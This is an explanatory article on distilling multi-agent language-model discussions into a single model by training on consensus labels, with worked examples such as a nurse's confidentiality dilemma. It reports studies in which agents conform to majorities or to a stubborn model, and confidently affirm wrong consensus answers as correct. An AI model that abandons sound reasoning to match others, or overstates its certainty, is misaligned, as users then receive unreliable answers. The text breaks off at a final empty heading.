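# Training a single language model on the consensus of a group of models

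## Background: group discussion, training data and questions without an answer key

Training on group consensus is a method for improving a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several language models, or several copies of one, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Developers then train one model to answer alone, using either the answer the group settles on or the record of the whole exchange. Researchers have built such systems since about 2024, mostly for mathematics, science and general knowledge, where they can check the group's answer against an answer key. They can run the same procedure just as easily on moral questions, which have no answer key.

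### What training does to a language model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment (a "token") in a text. To write a response, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This choice usually involves chance, so copies of the same model can give different answers to the same question.

The probabilities depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase, pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on far less data, usually for a narrower purpose. It changes the same parameters rather than adding a list of answers for the model to look up, so its effects spread to questions that appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Developers want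 this because they cannot train on every question in advance, but the effects of faults in the data spread too.

Three kinds of fine-tuning are relevant here. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in them. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any errors or overconfident tone.

In preference training, the data for each question contain either a preferred response and a rejected one, or a set of responses marked good or bad. Training makes the preferred or good responses more probable relative to the others. The labels come from a human rater, a list of correct answers or, in consensus training, the vote of a group of models.

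In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. One version uses "verifiable rewards", where a program can check the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, credit this version with substantial gains in language models' reasoning. A consensus reward instead depends on whether the response matches the group's answer.

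### How agents discuss a question

The usual procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MIT and Google Brain. An agent is one language model, or one copy of a model, in the discussion. Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. This exchange can run for several rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

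In one of the paper's examples, two agents had to work out how many gems were in a chest that held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the equation wrongly, tried out some values and arrived at 225. The other correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. With that solution in its prompt, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the third round, it also answered 595.

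Discussion also improved results on average. In the 2024 conference version of the paper by Du, Li and colleagues, a single agent solved 67% of a set of arithmetic problems, a majority vote among separate answers solved 75%, and discussion solved about 82%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The margins of error run from two to five points, so the gap between voting and discussion on the word problems could be due to chance. In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done.

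Du and colleagues also found that discussions typically converged on a single answer that was not necessarily correct, and that the agents would then confidently affirm it as correct and consistent with everyone else's. They described the agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that earlier training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that encouraged agents to hold on to their own solutions led to longer discussions and better final answers. Quick agreement was therefore partly a product of the prompt, and it is a poor sign of quality on its own.

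Most papers call this procedure "multi-agent debate", which is easily confused with an older method also called debate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the older method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave two debaters a short story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, also a language model, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. When the researchers trained the debaters to win, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

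In a judged debate, neither debater is supposed to give way, and the judge's verdict is the outcome whether or not they agree. The cooperative procedure, better called "discussion", has no judge, and its result is whatever the agents converge on.

A developer can also train on exchanges without looking for agreement in them. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) uses debate to tune a model to write in support of whichever side of a controversy the user specifies. Consensus training instead aims for one answer per question.

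### Why developers move the discussion into training

Discussion takes much more computation than a single response. Three agents over three rounds produce nine responses where a single model would produce one. Each agent must also process what the others wrote, and the amount of reading grows faster than the group does. If every agent reads every other agent's response, a round involves six readings with three agents and 56 with eight. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentArk* that computation can grow with the square of the number of agents. *GroupDebate* (2024) found that, over four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied the number of tokens by 36 to 49, depending on the task. An operator who used discussion in a chatbot would face roughly this increase for every query, and the user would have to wait for every round.

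Distillation moves the computation for group discussion to the training stage. In ordinary distillation, as *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) describes it, developers put a set of questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on its responses. The teacher can also be a group of models that holds one discussion for each training question. The student then answers new questions alone, generating a single response to each. The student need not be smaller than its teachers, and it can start as a copy of the same model whose copies held the discussion.

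Du and colleagues had already suggested this in 2023. In a remark on the cost of their procedure, they noted that discussions could serve as additional data to "self-improve the original base model". The following year Subramaniam and colleagues put a version of the idea into practice with DebateGPT. According to Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Debate*, DebateGPT used discussion to obtain better fine-tuning data for a single model that gives single responses, and dispensed with discussion once the model was in use. (ACC-Debate itself takes the other road. It trains a team of two models to discuss well, and keeps both of them at work when a question arrives.)

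In February 2024, another early system, *MAGDi* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2024), recorded discussions among GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2, three leading models of the time, on 1,000 questions from each of five benchmarks, and trained much smaller models on the records. The smaller models used up to nine times fewer tokens per question than the discussions. Later systems report similar trade-offs. *SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and Patankar, 2025) compressed a five-agent system with 40 billion parameters into a student with 6 billion that kept 88% of its accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained single models that gained 4.8% on average and ended only slightly behind the full discussion.

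It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the discussion itself. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 mostly small models, comparing three agents discussing over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so both methods had nine attempts. Discussion beat a single answer by three to seven points on tasks where the models had room to improve. It matched the vote on mathematics and general knowledge and lost to it by 2.3 points on commonsense questions, while using 3.4 times as many tokens.

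If that result holds more widely, a developer who wants only an answer to train on could get an equally good one without discussion. A discussion also produces a transcript of the first answers, criticisms and revisions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, point out that such a record preserves several routes to the same answer, along with the mistakes and corrections. Independent answers also contain the routes and mistakes, but not agents' corrections of one another.

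### The process from question to trained model

The systems differ in many details, but most of them fit the following outline.

1. **Question.** Developers assemble a set of questions, with or without correct answers attached.
2. **Discussion.** Several agents answer each question, receive one another's responses and revise, either for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. The software saves the transcript.
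3. **Label.** A rule, usually a majority vote over the final answers, reduces the discussion to one answer, the consensus label. The vote share, meaning the fraction of agents that gave this answer, may or may not survive the reduction.
4. **Dataset.** Developers pair the question with the label alone, with some of the agents' responses or with material from the transcript. They may sort the responses into a majority group, which matches the label, and a minority group, which does not.
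5. **Training.** One model undergoes supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning on this dataset.
6. **Single model.** The trained model receives a new question and answers it alone. It has no other agents to consult, and no vote takes place.
7. **Possible repetition.** Copies of the trained model hold the next discussions, and those discussions supply the next dataset.

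### When no one can check the answer

An answer key is a set of correct answers that people know independently of the models. For the chest of gems, the correct answer is 595, which anyone can check by adding 175, 140 and 280. A key has two separate uses in consensus training. Researchers can use it to filter the data before training, so that the model does not imitate discussions that reached a wrong answer, and to test afterwards whether the model has improved.

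Many of the systems above use the answer key for both. Chen and colleagues marked every response in a discussion as correct or incorrect, trained the student to imitate the correct ones and used the incorrect ones as a contrast. Luo and colleagues checked the group's final answer against the known one. The group proposes the reasoning in such a system, but what the student should copy is determined by the key, so agreement is not really the standard.

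In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model discuss questions from standard benchmarks, most of them mathematical. The training data treated majority responses as preferred and minority responses as not preferred, with no filter to remove cases where the majority was wrong. Accuracy still rose with the better training methods, often by a large amount. The researchers used the answer key only to test the model.

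They also argue, citing work in social psychology, that comparison makes judgments robust when truth is ambiguous, with majority reasoning as a "normative anchor" and minority views as a source of variation. Their experiments do not test this broader claim, because every benchmark they used has known answers.

In the next case, the key can do neither job. A patient learns that she carries an inherited mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer. Her sister may carry it too, and early screening could save the sister's life, but the patient forbids her doctor to tell anyone. Suppose five agents discuss whether the doctor should warn the sister, and four end in favor of a warning and one in favor of confidentiality. All seven steps run exactly as they did for the gems. The consensus label is "warn her", the four majority responses become the preferred examples, and a model trained on many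 such cases will tend to recommend a warning.

There is no answer key for filtering the group's discussion or for testing the trained model afterwards. Developers can measure how often the model matches the group and how consistently it repeats its own answers, but it could score well on both even if the group's judgment was bad. A survey of human opinion might stand in for a key, but it would only show what the respondents thought, which depends on who is asked. A majority of people could also be wrong, just as a majority of models could.

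Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, but the practical difficulty is the same either way as long as the parties to a moral dispute accept no common list of answers. Some moral questions don't raise this difficulty. Hardly anyone would object if a model learned that torturing animals for fun is wrong. The difficulty arises with dilemmas, where considerations that most people accept, such as confidentiality and the protection of life, support different answers.

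When agreement is the only standard, there is some reason to hope that a model learns the truth about sums, since careless errors tend to scatter over many wrong answers while correct calculations all give the same one. But the four votes for warning the sister might reflect either four sound arguments or a slant that the agents share because developers trained them on much the same text. The label would be the same in both cases. It would also be the same if all five agents had voted to warn her, so a model that trains only on the label gets no information that one agent in the actual vote disagreed.

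## How a discussion becomes a label

A short program can turn a discussion into a label. It finds each agent's final answer, counts the votes, breaks any tie and records the winning answer. A hypothetical example shows each step.

A dying man tells his nurse that he has a grown son from an earlier relationship. His wife and daughters don't know about the son, and he asks the nurse not to tell them. The family can see that something is troubling him and ask the nurse what it is. Five agents discuss whether she should keep the secret.

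| Agent | Round 1 | Reason in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep it | The secret belongs to the patient | Keep it | Keep it |
| B | Keep it | Patients must be able to trust nurses | Keep it | Keep it |
| C | Keep it | The news would add to the family's grief | Keep it | Keep it |
| D | Tell them | The son should have a chance to say goodbye | Keep it | Keep it |
| E | Tell them | The family will find out anyway and feel betrayed | Tell them | Keep it |

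In round 2, D wrote that the nurse could urge the patient to contact his son himself, which would give the son his chance without the nurse breaking a confidence. E kept its answer for one more round, then wrote only that the other four agreed and that it was updating its answer to match.

### Parsing, counting and breaking ties

For the chest of gems, the program only has to find the last number in each response. Answers to moral questions are written in sentences, so developers often give the agents a fixed list to choose from. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, prompted models to assign blame in everyday conflicts by choosing exactly one of five verdicts. An agent could mention doubt in its explanation, but the verdict had to contain one of the five labels "and NOTHING else". A parser that reads only the verdict therefore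 drops the doubt before any counting starts.

Next, the program counts how many agents gave each answer. The answer with the most votes is the majority answer, and the usual measure of agreement is its vote share:

agreement = (number of agents whose answer matches the majority answer) / M

where M is the number of agents. For the nurse, agreement is 3/5 = 0.6 in round 1, 0.8 in round 2 and 1.0 in round 3. The word "majority" is loose here, because an answer can win with less than half the votes. If five agents split 2–1–1–1 over four answers, the winner has an agreement of 0.4.

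An odd number of agents prevents ties only when there are two possible answers, since with more answers five agents can split 2–2–1. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) sent tied groups back for another round of discussion and then had them vote again. A program could also pick one of the tied answers at random or drop the question. Dropping it would remove the questions on which the agents were most divided, while another round of discussion gives the agents another chance to conform.

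Finally, the program writes the winning answer into the dataset. The nurse's entry reads "keep it", as it would have after any of the three rounds. The entry doesn't show that two of the five agents first gave the opposite answer. It also omits the group's reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the group cared most about the patient's wishes, trust in nurses or the family's grief. It doesn't mention the son or D's idea that the nurse should urge the patient to contact him, which may be the most useful thing in the discussion. It also leaves out who changed sides, and that D cited an argument while E cited a headcount.

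The final vote share is 1.0, so saving it would not help much. A developer who wanted to know whether the agents had disagreed at first would also have to save the first vote.

### Other rules for choosing the answer

Majority voting is the most common rule. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 46.4% of systems use it, while 5.2% use votes with unequal weights. The main alternatives are requiring unanimity, weighting votes by confidence, and having a separate model decide whether the agents agree.

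Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Three agents, all copies of a Llama 3 model, played different experts. Under the three consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers.

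With the smaller Llama model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. That average is misleading because voting led by 26 points on murder mysteries but only 0.2 points on another set of multistep questions. Consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tests. Raising the threshold from a majority to unanimity made little difference on most tasks, which is unsurprising because groups needed only 1.4 rounds on average to agree. Stricter thresholds did help with reading questions that could not be answered from the given text. Of the tasks tested, these questions are perhaps the closest to a dilemma where the right response is to decline to choose.

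One of the voting rules let agents approve as many answers as they liked. It failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer.

The best rule may also depend on the size of the models. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that requiring consensus generally worked better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting worked better with models of around 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated the discussion, even if it was badly flawed.

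A weighted vote gives some agents more influence than others. In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) asked ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Language models tend to report high confidence almost regardless of the question, so *ReConcile* converts the ratings into more widely spaced weights. A rating of 1.0 counts as a full vote, 0.9 or more but below 1.0 as 0.8 of a vote, 0.8 or more but below 0.9 as 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.8 as 0.3, and lower ratings as 0.1. The answer with the largest total wins.

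Weighting votes by confidence can reverse a label. Suppose the three agents who first wanted the nurse to keep the secret had each stated a confidence of 0.7, which gets a weight of 0.3, and the two who wanted her to tell had each stated 0.95, which gets a weight of 0.8. "Keep it" would score 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and "tell them" would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the minority would win. After round 3 the weights would no longer matter, because all the agents give the same answer.

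Weighted voting scored 79.0% on 100 commonsense questions, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority and 74.7% for the single most confident agent. The gain over a plain majority is small. The researchers chose the weights by comparing the accuracy of different sets on two benchmarks. No such comparison could show whether a confident agent deserves more influence on the nurse's question.

The agents don't need a fixed list of answers if a separate judge model decides whether they agree, as in some systems that train models to negotiate moral conflicts. But someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. A stricter judge might treat "keep it" and "keep it, but urge him to tell them" as different answers, which would lower the measured agreement.

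### Why the votes converge

The nurse's label was the same before and after discussion, and only the vote share changed. This seems to be the usual pattern. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, depending on the model. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reflected on their answers without discussion.

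More agreement is good news when it comes from better arguments. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round removed almost all disagreement, and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of this happened because agents took a second look at the question and aligned with the answers they were shown. Full discussion produced only slightly more agreement than showing the agents one another's answers without any reasoning. The two studies seem to differ on how much effect a second look has by itself, but both suggest that changes like E's are common. An agent may also write a plausible reason for a change it would have made anyway, so even D's explanation is weak evidence that the argument caused the change.

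Small changes in the prompt's wording also affect how readily agents yield to one another. Discussions were shorter when Du and colleagues asked agents for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" than when they asked them to use those opinions "as additional advice". A developer could raise agreement this way without improving the answers.

### Whether discussion improves the answer

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared the vote before any discussion with the vote after two, three or five rounds. With a Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and a vote over the first answers 76.9%. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

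The largest gap was in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents' first vote was right 99% of the time. After five rounds of discussion, the group's accuracy fell to 67%, below the 81% of a single agent. Du and colleagues had found that discussion did much better than voting on the same kind of problem, so the result depends on the models and prompts. With the Qwen agents, discussion did do slightly better than voting on commonsense and medical questions.

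One benchmark came closer to a value judgment. The agents had to choose which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or harmless, and their choices were scored against human preferences. Neither voting nor discussion scored above 54%, where guessing would score about 50%.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a positive number for each possible answer. It uses these numbers to draw a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, then picks an answer according to those probabilities. On average, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

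Suppose each of the five agents in the nurse's case starts with 3 for "keep it" and 2 for "tell them", so the chance of "keep it" is 3/5 = 0.6. If the first vote is 4–1 for keeping the secret, the numbers become 7 and 3, and the chance rises to 0.7. If it is 2–3, they become 5 and 5, and the chance falls to 0.5. The expected number of votes for "keep it" is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the expected chance in the next round is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before.

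The same holds for any starting numbers. If p is the current chance of an answer, S the sum of the agent's numbers and M the number of agents, the expected new chance is (pS + pM)/(S + M) = p. Such a process is called a martingale. Like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, it may move up or down, but its expected next value equals its current one.

The theorem is about single agents, and a majority vote can still be more accurate than the individual voters. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. But if discussion leads them to always agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the group is also right 60% of the time and voting no longer improves accuracy.

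The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbors' answers. For groups of different models, the proof covers only the pooled belief of the group. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of answers. Most importantly, it assumes that agents update only on the number of votes for each answer, so a careful argument has the same effect as a bare assertion. Experiments are needed to test whether agents actually update this way.

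In some experiments, discussion barely changed accuracy. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that standard discussion changed the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.4 points on one dataset and not at all on another. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families the group's beliefs moved outside the range of the starting opinions. The classic models, in which people average their neighbors' views, cannot reproduce this.

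Other theorists start from different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that discussion can beat the first vote under certain conditions. In Hu and colleagues' account, an agent uses the other responses as evidence about the concepts behind the question. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the vote-counting model but gives confident agents more weight. If more confident agents are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. More varied first answers can also help by raising the initial odds of success.

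The effect of discussion therefore depends on whether something pulls agents toward the correct answer. Choi and colleagues tested an artificial version in which an agent that reached the correct answer kept it permanently. On formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Because this version needs an answer key, they also tested a practical substitute in which agents kept, or sometimes copied, the majority's answer. It beat ordinary discussion on average but did slightly worse than voting at the start.

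The derivation doesn't assume that any answer is correct, so it also applies to moral questions. If identical agents treat responses as votes, each group becomes more uniform, but the model's average leaning over many discussions stays the same. The labels would then reflect the model's existing moral leanings, with vote shares that make those leanings look more settled than they were.

### Who gives way on moral questions

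Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied this process with questions of this kind. They collected posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected the 1,000 that had most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then had to agree on whether the poster, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or whether more information was needed. Each discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch to an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

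In the first setup, two models answered simultaneously and then read each other's responses. Depending on the pair, they agreed at once on 53–66% of the dilemmas and still disagreed after four rounds on 9–17%. The models differed greatly in how often they changed their first verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% (six of 1,000) of those with Gemini. Claude changed in 28.2% of its discussions with GPT-4.1 and 34.1% with Gemini, and Gemini changed in 33.3% with Claude and 41.2% with GPT-4.1.

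In the first round, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster and blamed the other party in about 80% of cases, whereas Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. After discussions with GPT-4.1, the agreed verdicts largely resembled GPT-4.1's own. A developer who used them as labels would mostly be copying the model that was least likely to change its verdict, and there is no evidence in the data that it was right more often.

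In the second setup, the models answered in turn, so later models could read the verdicts already given in that round. GPT-4.1 now readily deferred to earlier verdicts. It and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. When all three models took turns, nearly every discussion ended in agreement. The order also affected the verdict. GPT-4.1 steered over 70% of the dilemmas toward clearing the poster when it went first and Claude went last, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

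The researchers fitted a statistical model to the verdicts to separate stubbornness from conformity. The table gives the estimates as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, and includes the revision rates from the simultaneous setup for comparison.

| Model | Changed its first verdict | Odds ratio for repeating its own last verdict | Odds ratio for matching a verdict from earlier in the same round |
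|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2–34.1% | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3–41.2% | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Each earlier instance of a verdict in the same round thus multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about nine, but made almost no difference to Claude's. Claude responded more to verdicts from previous rounds, with an odds ratio of 1.47 for each, against 1.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.99 for Gemini. The exact sizes depend on the statistical model, but the differences between the three language models held up in most versions tried. This also makes GPT-4.1's two contrasting behaviors easier to understand. It rarely dropped a verdict it had already given, but tended to copy what it read when it had not yet given one.

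Answering in turn also makes a saved first vote a less reliable record of disagreement. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of the dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Agreement was near 90% when they answered in turn, but that figure includes copying, so it would make many contested dilemmas look easy.

Even a model's independent first vote in a discussion may differ from the answer it would give alone. Gemini cleared the poster in about 27% of cases when asked alone, but in about 51% when the prompt described a discussion, before it had read anything from another agent. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less.

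All three models also revised more often when the prompt made consensus as important as correctness. The rate at which GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3%, although the rate for Claude and Gemini rose slightly. These three models predate the current generation of reasoning models, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also ran each discussion only once.

Models gave more similar reasons when they agreed on a verdict. Another model tagged each explanation with up to five values, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. Two models that agreed on the verdict typically shared about three of the five, and the overlap was clearly smaller when they disagreed. Some of the difference between agreeing models is noise, since the tagging model did not fully match its own tags on a second run. Still, two models can give the same verdict for partly different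 reasons, and a label that records only the verdict leaves out that difference.

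## Supervised training on answers and transcripts

Once each question has a consensus label, the developer has to choose what the model should imitate. The label for the nurse's question is only "keep it", which doesn't show the model how to reach that answer. Most systems therefore train on the agents' own responses and use the label only to select among them.

### The simplest recipe

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version in which three copies of a model discuss a question. A program then keeps every response that matches the consensus label, and one copy of the model is fine-tuned on those responses with supervised learning. The paper calls this a "ground truth" dataset and puts the phrase in quotation marks because the dataset is built without an answer key.

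In the nurse's case, the program would keep all five final responses, including the one from agent E, whose only reason was that the other four agreed. If it took the vote after round 1 instead, it would keep three responses and throw away both arguments for telling the family.

The researchers trained four models on 500 questions each of arithmetic, grade-school word problems and competition mathematics from the MATH benchmark, then tested them on other questions of the same kinds. Their main results are for groups of trained models that still discuss every question. The results for one model working alone come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The table combines the ablation results with the scores before training, in percent.

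| Model | Test | Untrained, alone | Fine-tuned, alone | Untrained, discussing | Fine-tuned, discussing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Arithmetic | 88.3 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Phi-3 | Word problems | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Phi-3 | MATH | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Mistral | Arithmetic | 10.8 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Mistral | Word problems | 35.6 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| Mistral | MATH | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
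| Llama 3 | Arithmetic | 43.2 | 44.0 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3 | Word problems | 75.0 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 | MATH | 46.8 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 82.0 | 87.2 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Word problems | 75.6 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 46.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 |

On MATH, fine-tuning raised Phi-3's score from 45.6% to 50.2% when it answered alone. Copies of the fine-tuned model scored 56.8% when they discussed the problems. Reporting 56.8% as the score of a single fine-tuned model would make its gain look more than twice as large as it was.

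Averaged over the twelve rows, fine-tuning added 4.2 points to a model answering alone, a little over half of the 7.7 points added by discussion without any training. Untrained copies in discussion beat the fine-tuned model alone in every row except Llama 3 on word problems.

GPT-3.5 gained nothing on word problems, although discussion raised its score by almost eight points. Most of these scores have a standard error of one to two points, so small differences such as Mistral's on MATH mean little. But eleven of the twelve scores rose, so the method seems to work.

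Supervised training worked even though many of the labels must have been wrong. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, Phi-3's groups mislabeled nearly half of the MATH problems, and Mistral's groups mislabeled about 80% of the arithmetic problems. Mistral still improved from 10.8% to 17.7% on arithmetic. One likely reason is that careless errors vary, so imitation reinforces the correct method more than any particular mistake. If the agents shared a bias, its errors would not vary in this way, and imitation could reinforce them.

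The study doesn't directly test whether discussion produced better training data than a plain vote. The closest comparison is with models fine-tuned on the majority of independent answers, which also had the advantage of a three-way vote in the test. They still scored lower than the discussion-trained model answering alone in five of the twelve cases, which is some evidence that discussion improved the data, at least for the three smaller models.

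After one round of training, accuracy on MATH stopped improving and began to fall, a problem that belongs to repeated training.

### Training on the reasoning

Luo and colleagues, who built AgentArk, first fine-tuned five models on questions and correct answers without any reasoning. After training on grade-school word problems, four of the five did worse on new problems of the same kind, and Llama 3's score fell from 75.3% to 63.6%. After training on medical exam questions, all five improved on such questions, by 3.4 to 7.8 points.

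The difference probably arises because many exam questions depend on recalling a fact, whereas a word problem takes several steps, which a model that learns to give the answer directly may skip. The training answers here were correct, so consensus answers without reasoning, some of them wrong, would probably not have done better.

AgentArk therefore trains on traces. A trace is the reasoning that one agent wrote on the way to its answer. In the simplest of its three methods, the student learns to reproduce a trace and then the answer. The loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

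loss = −[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁, x) + log p(y | r, x) ]

Here x is the question, r is the trace, rₜ is its t-th token and y is the answer. The sum covers the student's probability for each token of the trace, given the question and the preceding tokens. The last term covers the answer, given the question and the whole trace. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the student has most to learn from the parts of the agent's text to which it gave the lowest probability. Since a trace is usually much longer than an answer, most of the loss comes from the trace.

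Another method trains the student on several different traces for the same question, with equal weight. A large model compares the traces of the agents that answered correctly and picks up to three that take different routes, for example by breaking the problem down in another order. If fewer than two agents answered correctly, the program leaves the question out.

The most elaborate method adds a process reward model, which scores each step of a response rather than only the final answer. The researchers train it to give higher scores to steps that fit the group's consensus than to conflicting steps from other agents. The student then writes several responses to each question, and training makes responses that score above the average for that question more probable and those below it less probable. This is reinforcement learning rather than supervised training. It took about 20 hours on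 eight high-end chips, compared with six hours on one chip for training on single traces and eight hours on one chip for training on several.

In the main setup, five copies of a larger model discussed each question for up to three rounds. The researchers ran 120 experiments with different teachers, students, methods and datasets. The average gain was 4.8%, but gains varied widely. The table gives three examples, with the lowest and highest scores over twelve combinations of teacher and training data.

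| Student and test | Untrained | Single traces | Several different traces | Scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, word problems | 88.2 | 85.6–87.7 | 86.1–89.6 | 88.4–89.2 |
| Gemma-7B, word problems | 51.1 | 54.7–75.3 | 58.2–74.8 | 51.7–63.6 |
| Gemma-7B, medical questions | 49.3 | 42.0–51.4 | 38.4–51.0 | 49.3–50.8 |

Training on single traces made Qwen3-8B worse at word problems every time, while Gemma-7B, which had much more room to improve, gained up to 24 points. But the same method usually lowered its score on medical questions, so imitation can damage one ability while building another. Scoring the steps never left a student below its starting score, although many of the gains were under one point.

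Increasing the group from five agents to ten and then twenty slightly improved the 8-billion-parameter student, but the 0.6-billion-parameter student gained nothing and sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that the smallest model could not absorb such varied reasoning.

The training also changed how the students wrote. Another language model rated their responses for signs of checking intermediate steps, and the average rose from 2.4 before training to between 3.5 and 4.1, depending on the method. In one example, an untrained model correctly counts 27 colored eggs, then writes that the answer is 24 and repeatedly rechecks its sum. The AgentArk model reaches 27 in four steps and stops. All five agents in the accompanying discussion also answered 27, so the example shows tidier reasoning rather than a correction learned from other agents.

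### Corrective traces

To show the student real corrections, AgentArk favors corrective traces, in which an agent starts with a wrong answer and reaches the right one after reading criticism. The agent that corrected its count of the gems produced such a trace. A student that sees only flawless solutions gets no examples of how to notice and repair a mistake.

Subramaniam and colleagues collect similar examples without an answer key. Their full system trains several models, including "critics" that revise the group's first answers. Each critic is trained on discussions in which its last answer matches the consensus label. Some of these discussions show the critic correcting a first answer that did not match, and others show it keeping one that did. A mixing weight sets the share of each kind in the training data.

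Under this rule, any move toward the consensus counts as a correction. On the nurse's question, both D and E would qualify, even though only D gave an argument for changing sides. Both records would train the model to start on the family's side and end on the patient's. An agent that started with the majority and ended in the minority would not qualify, however good its reasons were.

On arithmetic problems, the program can use an answer key to distinguish an agent that found its mistake from one that gave in to a wrong majority. It can't do this on moral questions, which have no answer key. Since divided groups usually settle on the answer that most agents gave first, most "corrections" on moral questions would probably be agents in the minority switching to the majority's answer.

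### Discussions as graphs

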